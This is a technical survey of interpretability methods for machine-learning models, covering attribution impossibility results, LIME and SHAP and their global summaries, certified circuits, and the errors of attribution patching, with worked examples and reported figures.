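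Suppose a user has a rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls, and that the rule gives the answer "falls" with probability p when the attribution is 3. It is then right about B with probability p and right about A with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the model and guessed by flipping a biased coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a higher sum, whichever two local behaviors the user wants to tell apart. A rule could still be right about most of the models that people train.

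The plain gradient is not complete, and it does distinguish A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighborhood of x, but how small depends on the model. For any fixed width, a model can be flat at x and still rise steeply within that width.

Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. This requires a limit on how steep the model can be, since otherwise the queries could miss an effect confined to an arbitrarily narrow spike. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1 and the output departs from its starting value by 0.01 somewhere in a range of width 0.05. Unless the peak lies near the edge, the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch about 0.02 wide, which is 40% of the range. Five random queries then have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding the effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially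 with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

### Collecting more explanations

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether collecting many explanations helps when one is not enough, focusing on tabular data. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction alone did not rule out. If the model could be any differentiable function, any finite set of gradients is uninformative. The proof alters the function in a tiny neighborhood of each explained input, which can produce any slope there without changing the output at any sampled input.

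Limiting only the size of the gradient does not help. The bound on the error of extension applies if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A gradient therefore supports a claim about other inputs only if its rate of change is limited too.

Günther and colleagues consider only what a user can rule out with certainty. A thousand gradients that all agree might still make a global claim probable, but the paper leaves that question to future work.

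### No explanation is best for every neighborhood

LIME and plain gradients fall outside the theorem about complete and linear methods, but a result in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) covers them too. The paper shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network around x, and differ only in the neighborhood and the measure of error. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and matches the network's gradients, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise goes to zero. Integrated gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME switches features on and off and matches the network's outputs.

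The theorem assumes a class of simple models and an error measure that is zero only for a perfect match. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in the class achieves. Every explanation from the class then has an error of at least d in some neighborhood, however accurate it is in its own neighborhood. This is because the explanation's worst-case error is at least d, so it has an error of at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighborhood that contains that input.

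The line that best approximates x² between 0 and 4 is 4x − 2. Its largest error is 2, at 0, 2 and 4, and every other line has a larger error somewhere in that range. The tangent at 3, 6x − 9, is accurate to within 0.01 between 2.9 and 3.1 but is off by 9 at 0.

If the network is linear, d is zero and an explanation fitted around one input can recover the whole model. Otherwise, asking for the most faithful explanation makes sense only if we name the inputs it should cover. The theorem does not establish how common the bad neighborhoods are, because a single bad input is enough to satisfy it.

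### The cost of computing an explanation

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and anyone who has both savings and a guarantor. For an applicant with a high income, income alone is a local sufficient reason. A global sufficient reason must determine the prediction for every applicant, so here it contains all three features.

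*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) assumes binary features and a binary output, and classifies how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

| Model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

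Polynomial time counts as feasible. Computer scientists generally believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

In a linear model, each feature's weight and value show how far it pushes the score. To find the fewest features that guarantee the decision on one input, one selects those with the strongest push until the rest cannot reverse it. The global question is whether a feature can ever change the decision. A feature with a small weight can do so only if some combination of the others brings the score very close to the threshold, and finding such a combination is a hard problem called subset sum.

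For neural networks, even checking one candidate set of features is coNP-complete, both locally and globally. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and the smallest is one of these. But Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal global reason, which consists of every feature that can change the output for at least one input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network, can therefore find this reason by testing the features one at a time.

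Local answers can even be combined into the global one without error. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can flip a prediction. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest set sharing a feature with every local contrastive reason is the smallest global sufficient reason. In the lender example, savings alone can flip the decision for a low earner with a guarantor, a guarantor alone can flip it for a low earner with savings, and income alone can flip it for someone with neither, so the set must contain all three features. But combining local answers this way requires the contrastive reasons for every possible input, and 30 yes-or-no features allow about a billion inputs.

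*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out that the global answer may also reveal little, because it often includes nearly every feature. The paper relaxes the requirement so that fixing the features only has to preserve predictions with a chosen average probability over a dataset. Finding a set from which no feature can be dropped then takes polynomial time, even for neural networks, while the local version of the problem remains NP-hard.

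The difference arises because fixing another feature can lower the probability that the output stays the same for a single input, but never lowers the average of this probability over all inputs. For example, x₁ OR x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 0). If both features vary at random, the output is still 1 in 75% of cases, but if x₂ is fixed at 0, this falls to 50%. The efficient result applies only to the chosen dataset, and it identifies which features matter but not how the model uses them.

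### Whether trained networks are worst cases

These theorems concern worst cases, which training may not produce. The networks Hanin and Rolnick trained on digits had far fewer linear regions than the maximum possible, and there is no obvious reason why training would bend a network exactly where that would make an attribution misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and computed attributions at 20 test inputs. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

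Local explanations can also fail on simple models. One example is the family of models ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At an input of 1, with a baseline of mean 0 and mean square 0.6, a complete method gives the attribution 0.4a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for higher powers. Correlated features cause further problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with one correlated group, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models disagree about them.

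The objection does show that the theorems don't rule out good explanations of particular networks, as the gradient results on tabular data illustrate. But a user who relies on a network being well behaved needs evidence, either a bound on its curvature or a test of the explanation against the model. The experiments above used small networks and input features, so they did not test the internal components of language models.

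### Circuits with proofs attached

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous region. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. To find the circuit, they start from the whole network and remove components one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove that the difference stays within a set tolerance.

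One of their guarantees holds for every input within a small distance of chosen images, with the removed components fixed at zero. Another holds only for the chosen images, but the removed components can take any values they could reach across a continuous region of inputs.

On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a standard search that checked only sampled inputs took a fraction of a second and found circuits of about 16 filters, but only 46.5% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The certified circuits all stayed within it, but they averaged 19 filters and each took about 50 minutes to find. On TaxiNet, another image dataset, only 9.5% of the circuits found by the standard search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Current verifiers restrict the method to small vision networks.

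Removing components one at a time can also mislead. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a circuit combines three components by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component computes x₂ and the other two compute x₁, so the copies of x₁ cancel. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. Testing only single removals would make these two unnecessary components look essential. This problem disappears if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their two guarantees ensure this.

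In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead certify that a circuit would stay the same if the examples used to find it changed slightly. In their default setting for images, they delete each example with probability 0.6, run the search again, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the search selects it more than 95% of the time. With 99.9% confidence, it would then stay in the circuit if any single example were inserted, deleted or substituted. With larger datasets, the guarantee covers more edits, up to 59 in their tests. The method also works on GPT-2 Small, where the certified circuit for one name-prediction task matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 58% fewer connections.

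This certificate covers datasets near the original one but does not bound the difference between circuit and model on any input. That difference can be large. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalization, but they tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that is right where the model is nearly always wrong does not explain the model's behavior on those images, even if the circuit's membership is stable.

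## Local surrogate models and the global summaries built from them

People still widely use LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) to explain single predictions of models whose internal workings they cannot inspect. Users who want to understand the whole model combine many of these explanations into a global summary. Several audits have tested how trustworthy these summaries are.

### How LIME fits a linear model around one input

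*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is designed to explain any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. To explain why a model rates a film review as positive, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and allowing only a few words to have a coefficient.

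Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is a changed version of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words of x are kept in z. D measures distance, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of words small.

The width σ can change the sign of the surrogate's slope. For example, f(x) = x³ − x has a slope of −1 at x = 0. If the samples are spread evenly along the x-axis, their weights form a bell curve with variance σ²/2, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.5σ² − 1. That slope is −0.94 for a width of 0.2 and +0.5 for a width of 1, and each is correct for its own neighborhood.

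Random sampling is another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this variation, but *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists instability under small sampling changes among the method's known problems.

In its original tests, LIME found more than 90% of the features known to be important to simple classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A few local explanations were enough for most students to notice the cue because the classifier used it on nearly every image.

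### SHAP's additive form

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an explanation as a sum, g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M. Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present in the model's input and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is that feature's score.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 20 points with no information, 40 with income alone, 30 with savings alone, and 70 with both. Income adds 20 points when it is included first and 40 when it is included second, so SHAP gives it the average, 30. Savings add 10 points when included first and 30 when included second, so they get 20. Added to the starting 20 points, these values give the correct total of 70. But adding only income's 30 points to the starting 20 gives 50, while the model gives 40 with income alone. The extra 10 points are half of the interaction between income and savings, which SHAP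 splits equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee prove that these scores, called Shapley values, are the only ones with three properties: they add up to the prediction, they are zero for missing features, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only once someone has defined the model's output when a feature is unknown.

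That decision can determine whether a feature seems to matter. Suppose half of all applicants have both a high income and large savings, and the other half have neither. The model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores savings. For a high earner, the scores must add up to 0.5, which is the model's output of 1 minus its average output of 0.5.

One option is to average over real applicants with the same savings. All of them have high incomes, so knowing the savings already raises the output to 1, and savings get half the credit, 0.25. The other option is to keep the savings fixed and draw the income at random from all applicants, which gives savings no credit. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first option, but their standard approximations assume independent features, which amounts to the second.

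SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but it also uses large changes to the input. For example, with 15 features, its regression form gives the same weight to an input with 14 features removed as to an input with one removed.

### Representative cases and averages

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with LIME, selects a few explained cases for a person to read. It scores each word by the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all cases, then looks for the set of cases whose words have the highest total score. It builds the set by repeatedly adding the case that raises the total most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

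"Why Should I Trust You?" tested SP-LIME on two classifiers that sort texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first was more accurate on held-out data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online were more likely to pick the classifier that did better on new web pages when they saw cases chosen by SP-LIME than when they saw random ones. SP-LIME doesn't show how many other inputs each case represents, so readers have to generalize for themselves.

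A more common summary ranks features by their average absolute score over the dataset. Suppose a model compares the risk of ten patients with that of a healthy person.

| Feature | Scores of the ten patients | Average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +2 for five younger patients, −2 for five older ones | 0 | 2 |
| Smoking | +2 for all ten | 2 | 2 |
| Mutation | +20 for one patient, 0 for the other nine | 2 | 2 |

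The ranking gives all three features equal importance. It doesn't show that the drug lowers older patients' predicted risk, or that the mutation has a very large effect on one patient's prediction and none on the others'.

In interviews for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), all ten machine-learning developers said they used this kind of ranking somewhere in their work. The study compared it with three other ways to rank features by the same SHAP scores: the full range of a feature's scores, the range without outliers, and how often a feature is among the top three for a person.

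In a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, capital gain ranked third by average absolute score (0.73), well ahead of hours worked (0.43). But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extreme values. The rankings differ because each summarizes a different aspect of the same scores.

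Okeson and colleagues then asked seven of the developers to describe a model, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. The extra rankings made them less certain that they understood it, though some of the change may have come from spending longer with the model. Five of the seven discussed using disagreements between rankings to find insights or bugs, and one developer noticed patients with implausibly low blood pressure, probably a data error. The developers also doubted that they would have time for four rankings in their normal work.

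### Summaries that keep more of the context

Clustering groups cases with similar explanations. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) convert each case's feature scores into percentages, compare cases by how their scores rank the features, and describe each group by its most central case. They tested this on artificial data in which only feature A mattered for half the cases and only feature B for the rest. The method split 2,000 cases into groups of 953 and 1,047. In one group, 93% of the importance was on A, and in the other, 95% was on B.

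This was an easy test because the two halves also had feature values in separate ranges. The percentages also discard signs, so in the hospital example, a younger patient with a drug score of +2 and an older one with a score of −2 would look identical if their other scores matched.

With a fast enough method, one can plot every score instead of averaging them. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) developed TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time for models built from decision trees. They estimate that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the basic scores for their kidney disease data, and over three years for the interactions.

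Their plots for a model of mortality in 14,407 people show rare but large effects that an average would hide. They also show that a blood pressure of 180 raises the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Separating the interactions shows that the gap in predicted risk between men and women is largest at age 60.

In another test, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a hospital's records, so they knew the right answer in advance. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of one room's contribution to the error showed when it began.

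TreeExplainer's Shapley values are exact in that they contain no sampling error, but they do not predict what the model would do if a patient's blood pressure changed. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) also objects that an explanation is itself a black box if a user learns only that a predicted mortality rate of 4 is the sum 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, with no reason to accept those numbers or to add them.

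*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that builds a curve from many small steps. To plot the effect of age, ALE divides the ages in the data into narrow intervals. For each person in an interval, it runs the model with age set to the upper end and again with age set to the lower end, leaving everything else unchanged. It averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval, then adds up the averages from the youngest age onwards.

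An older method, the partial dependence plot, sets everyone's age to 20, then to 30, and so on. This can produce people aged 20 with 40 years of work experience, and the model's predictions for them have no basis in its training data. Apley tested both methods on 50 neural networks trained on data where x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the true function was x₁ + x₂². The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

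If the model is a sum of one-variable functions, ALE recovers each of them up to a constant. The small steps remove most of the error from extrapolation, but averaging can still mislead when features interact. For f = x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, the ALE curve for x₁ is flat, although raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by x₂. If the inputs instead have correlation ρ, the curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2 (Apley omits the ½). The curve is U-shaped when ρ is positive, yet for any fixed x₂ the output is a straight line in x₁. Apley warns against interpreting such curves without also plotting the interaction.

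### Testing claims drawn from a few explanations

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) wrote down the general rules that a reader might infer from a few explanations and counted how often the rules held. In one film review, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might infer from these two scores that the model relies on very positive words and ignores words like "for" and "the".

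The rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 was right for only 3.1% of those words. To be right for 90% of them, it needed a range from −0.01 to 1, so the sign of their effect generalized fairly well but its size did not. The rule that common function words score between −0.05 and 0.05 was right 64% of the time.

Reading more explanations was of limited help. Zhou and colleagues tried samples of 1, 10 and 30 reviews and three ways of deriving rules from them. With ten reviews, only one combination produced a rule that was right more than 80% of the time. Choosing reviews with SP-LIME generally made the rules less accurate than choosing them at random, because SP-LIME favors variety and so underrepresents common words.

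They then spent about three hours building nine rules from 300 reviews. On new reviews, 89.4% of word scores fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen score would fall within them about 74% of the time. These tests measure how well the rules predict SHAP scores, not whether the scores describe the model correctly.

### Models that treat artificial inputs differently

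LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, which the model may treat differently from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide discrimination. Using data on reoffending, violent crime and credit, they built classifiers that decided by race or gender alone when a record looked real, and by an unrelated feature when it looked artificial. LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations for these classifiers.

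Averaging thousands of such explanations would not reveal the bias, because they all depend on artificial inputs. The attack is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on explanations of a model a company supplies. But these classifiers still discriminated on real records, so comparing their decisions across racial groups or between men and women would have exposed the bias.

### Surrogates for language models

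Deleting words from a sentence often leaves text that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) therefore uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent replacements, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead applies LIME to whole sentences, arguing that removing single tokens corrupts the syntax and produces unfamiliar inputs. Both methods also change what the explanation measures. Replacing words measures the effect of one wording compared with another, and scoring whole sentences does not show which word was responsible.

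Random outputs cause another difficulty. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the guarantees for Shapley values depend on the same input always giving the same output, whereas language models usually sample their answers. Suppose a model approves an application 70% of the time whether or not a particular sentence is present. One run with the sentence and one without will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so an irrelevant sentence would often seem to matter. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the problem but requires more computation, and exact Shapley values for a prompt of 20 sentences already require testing about a million combinations of sentences.

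*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favorable. It proves that one version of Shapley values respects several principles drawn from finance, and concludes that the method is reliable for text models, though the amount of computation it needs is a notable limitation. The proofs support using the scores to divide up one prediction, but they do not show that a word will have a similar score in another document, which is where the rules from film reviews failed.

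Some researchers use an open language model as a surrogate for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that models can attend to the same tokens and still differ in which parts of the input matter. Their internal responses to a changed input were similar in size but not in direction. An explanation of the open model is therefore weak evidence about the closed one, even when their attention patterns match.

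### Ten thousand correct coefficients

A linear regression avoids all these difficulties, since each coefficient holds for every input and every size of change, and the effects add up exactly. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* argues that such a model can still be impossible to understand as a whole. In its example, a regression has 10,000 features and a correct explanation for each coefficient. The only general statement about how the features combine may be that all 10,000 effects add up, which is true but not useful to most people.

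The paper's criterion requires explaining how the parts combine, as well as the parts themselves. If the features fall into natural groups, such as demographics and laboratory results, grouping them can satisfy this criterion. The paper shows this for PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. It explains 12 predictors separately, combines them into four clinical groups, and then explains how the groups produce the final risk.

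Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who reads it and why, so the criterion sets no fixed limit on the number of features. Some global questions can also be answered without understanding the whole model. For example, an auditor can check whether the 10,000-feature regression directly uses an applicant's age by looking at one coefficient.

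## Attribution patching measured against exact interventions

Audits of surrogate models usually lack a true explanation to compare with. Attribution patching is easier to check because it predicts the result of an activation patch, which researchers can then run. Any difference between the predicted and actual results is the error from extending a local linear approximation to the full patch.

### The algorithm and its cost

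Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the score. When a component outputs several numbers, the method does this for each number and adds the products.

Suppose an attention head outputs (1, 2) on the first prompt and (3, 1) on the second, and the score's slopes with respect to these two numbers are 0.5 and −1. The first number rises by 2 and the second falls by 1, so the estimated change in the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. If the real patch raises the score by 1.6, the estimate is 25% too high.

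Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one on 100 prompt pairs takes 102,400 forward runs. Attribution patching takes two forward runs and one backward run per pair, for a total of 300. The gap is wider for neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of them in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, treating each neuron as separate at each position of a 1,024-token prompt.

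By 2017, researchers were using similar formulas to remove unneeded parts of image networks. Nanda later brought the idea to language models, and in 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to edges, the connections between components.

### Saturation and cancellation

Both failures that Kramár and colleagues identified make attribution patching miss important components. The first is attention saturation. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, small changes in its score barely affect it.

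With two positions, a score advantage of 6 gives the first position an attention weight of 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.0025. If a patch removes the advantage, the estimate from this slope is that the weight will fall by 0.015, but it actually falls by 0.498, about 34 times as much. AtP*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them.

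The second problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.1.

AtP* therefore repeats the backward run once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the results and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The sum is 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The exact match is a coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible.

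Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward runs each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, including the runs needed to confirm them. Attribution patching needed far fewer runs than the other approximations, and AtP* needed fewer still. They tested only how well the methods ranked components, not whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate, because they planned to confirm the top candidates with real patches.

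### Curvature and the remainder

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the sizes. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and M the score as a function of that activation. The Taylor expansion then splits the error in two:

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the activation. If H changes at a rate of at most L along the path from a to a + δ, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

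Adding a quadratic term to a linear estimate can improve it for small steps and worsen it for large ones. The function 1 − e⁻ˣ, which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off, is an example. For a step of 0.1 from x = 0, the linear term is 0.1 and the quadratic term is −0.005. Their sum, 0.095, matches the exact value to three decimal places. For a step of 3 from x = 0, the terms are 3 and −4.5, which sum to −1.5. The exact value is 0.95, so the quadratic term increases the error and gives the estimate the wrong sign.

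Zhang and Wang found almost no relationship between the curvature of the score and the local curvature of a neuron, which is known from the second derivative of its activation function. The correlation was 0.04 across three model families, and the two curvatures differed in size by factors of 2 to 66. A correction based on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

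The chain rule shows why. If a neuron computes f(z) and the rest of the network turns the result into a score g(f(z)), the second derivative of the score is

g″(f(z)) · f′(z)² + g′(f(z)) · f″(z)

Local curvature appears only in the second term, where the downstream slope g′ multiplies it, so a strongly curved neuron adds almost nothing if it has little influence on the output. A neuron's effect on the score can curve sharply even when the neuron is on a straight stretch of its activation function (f″ = 0), if later layers respond nonlinearly. AtP* recalculates the softmax immediately after a query or key, which leaves most of this downstream curvature uncorrected.

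### Correcting with Hessian-vector products

The correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the attribution patching estimate. Computing it requires only the product Hδ, not the whole Hessian H. A second backward pass gives Hδ by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. Their bound on the error falls in proportion to 1/K². For example, as x goes from 0 to 3, 1 − e⁻ˣ rises by 0.95. Three steps give an estimate of 0.75, an error of 0.20, and six steps give 0.91, an error of 0.04.

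The tests of the correction covered three tasks and models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, known as indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the year task, it reads a sentence about a war that began in a given year, such as 1732, and completes it with a later year. The third task is recalling facts. The reported error is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. If those effects run from −1 to 3, an error of 18% means an average miss of 0.72.

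| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

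The figures for Gemma-2-2B on the year task are the least reliable because, as the paper notes, this model's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers the task relies on. On the name task in Pythia-410M, swapping the names changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots, as it did for 1 − e⁻ˣ. Using five smaller steps instead brings the error back below that of the uncorrected estimate.

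Curvature probably does not explain the errors that remain on factual recall. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, a method that must converge to the exact effect with enough steps. For Gemma-2-2B, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the error with five corrected steps. Two different approximations of the same integral are unlikely to agree so closely unless both are already near its true value. On the name task in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error either, which was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The remaining errors may come from some mismatch between the estimated quantity and the measured one, but the paper does not identify it.

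Attribution patching estimated the effects of large components less accurately than those of small ones. Across all attention heads, including the many with small effects, its median error was 4% to 7%, and one correction reduced this to about 1% or less. For the whole residual stream at one position, the median error was 42% to 45%. Neurons had errors of 4% to 6% when patched after their activation function and 33% to 35% when patched before it, because the estimate then also has to approximate that function. For features from a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 Small, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, even without correction.

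### What the correction costs

An exact patch of one head takes one forward run. Ten-step integrated gradients for one head take ten forward and ten backward runs, so they use more compute than the exact patch they approximate. The single-step correction also uses more compute than the exact patch if each head needs its own Hessian-vector product.

For large models, Zhang and Wang avoid this by changing all the components together, calculating one product and taking each component's share from it. But that product includes interactions between components. For M(a, b) = a + b + ab, with both variables going from 0 to 1, the slope correctly predicts that raising a alone adds 1. The shared product gives 1.5, as integrated gradients does, because it assigns half of the interaction to a. This single-product method is therefore closer to dividing up the joint effect than to predicting the effect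 of a single patch.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed the separate version in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In Gemma-2-9B, five-step corrections for 256 neurons took about 170 seconds per layer. Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, because the computer can process many patches in one batch. Exact patching is therefore the better choice for measuring the effects of single components accurately.

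### Predicting which estimates are wrong

The reliability score from Zhang and Wang divides the quadratic term by the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

For 1 − e⁻ˣ and a step of 0.1, R is 0.05, and the actual error is 4.8% of the estimate. For a step of 3, R is 1.5, which suggests an error of 150%, but the actual error is 68%. R correctly indicates a large error but overstates it. R is a reliable estimate of the error only when the remainder is small compared with the quadratic term.

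In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used the score to look for bad estimates, meaning those off by more than 50%. A randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50). A threshold of 0.3 catches 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the estimates above it are bad. Out of 1,000 components, about 400 would exceed the threshold, of which 144 would have bad estimates, and the threshold would miss another 18 bad estimates.

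The score did much better on components with larger changes or larger effects. The AUC was above 0.97 in every model tested once the lowest quarter of components by either measure was left out. Most of the score's mistakes are therefore on components that matter little, where even a tiny absolute error can be large in relative terms.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. However, calculating R already requires the quadratic term, which is the entire single-step correction. Screening can save work only if the next step takes more computation, such as a multi-step correction or a real patch.

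### Errors that survive averaging

Researchers usually average a component's effect over many prompts. Averaging would remove most of the error if the estimates were too high on some prompts and too low on others. But if the estimates for three prompts are too high by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, their average is too high by 0.4.

The errors that Zhang and colleagues measured were mostly of this persistent kind. They patched all the heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the name task, factual recall and subject-verb agreement. When they split some of the prompts into two halves, the heads' average errors in one half correlated with those in the other at between 0.57 and 0.81. Different heads also tended to err in the same direction. After averaging over prompts, the mean error across heads was 81% to 96% as large as the mean absolute error, whereas it would have been near zero if positive and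 negative errors had balanced. A sum of these averages over many heads would therefore be biased too, even if the heads did not interact.

Because the errors recur, a few exact patches can correct them. Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, makes 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculates the average error for each measured head, and adds that average to the head's estimated effect on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% for one model and 79% for the other, although only 13% to 18% of the heads had been measured. Averaging the 1,600 exact effects directly gave 6 to 15 times as much error, because a head's effect varies more across prompts than its estimation error does, and a few prompts are too few to average it accurately.

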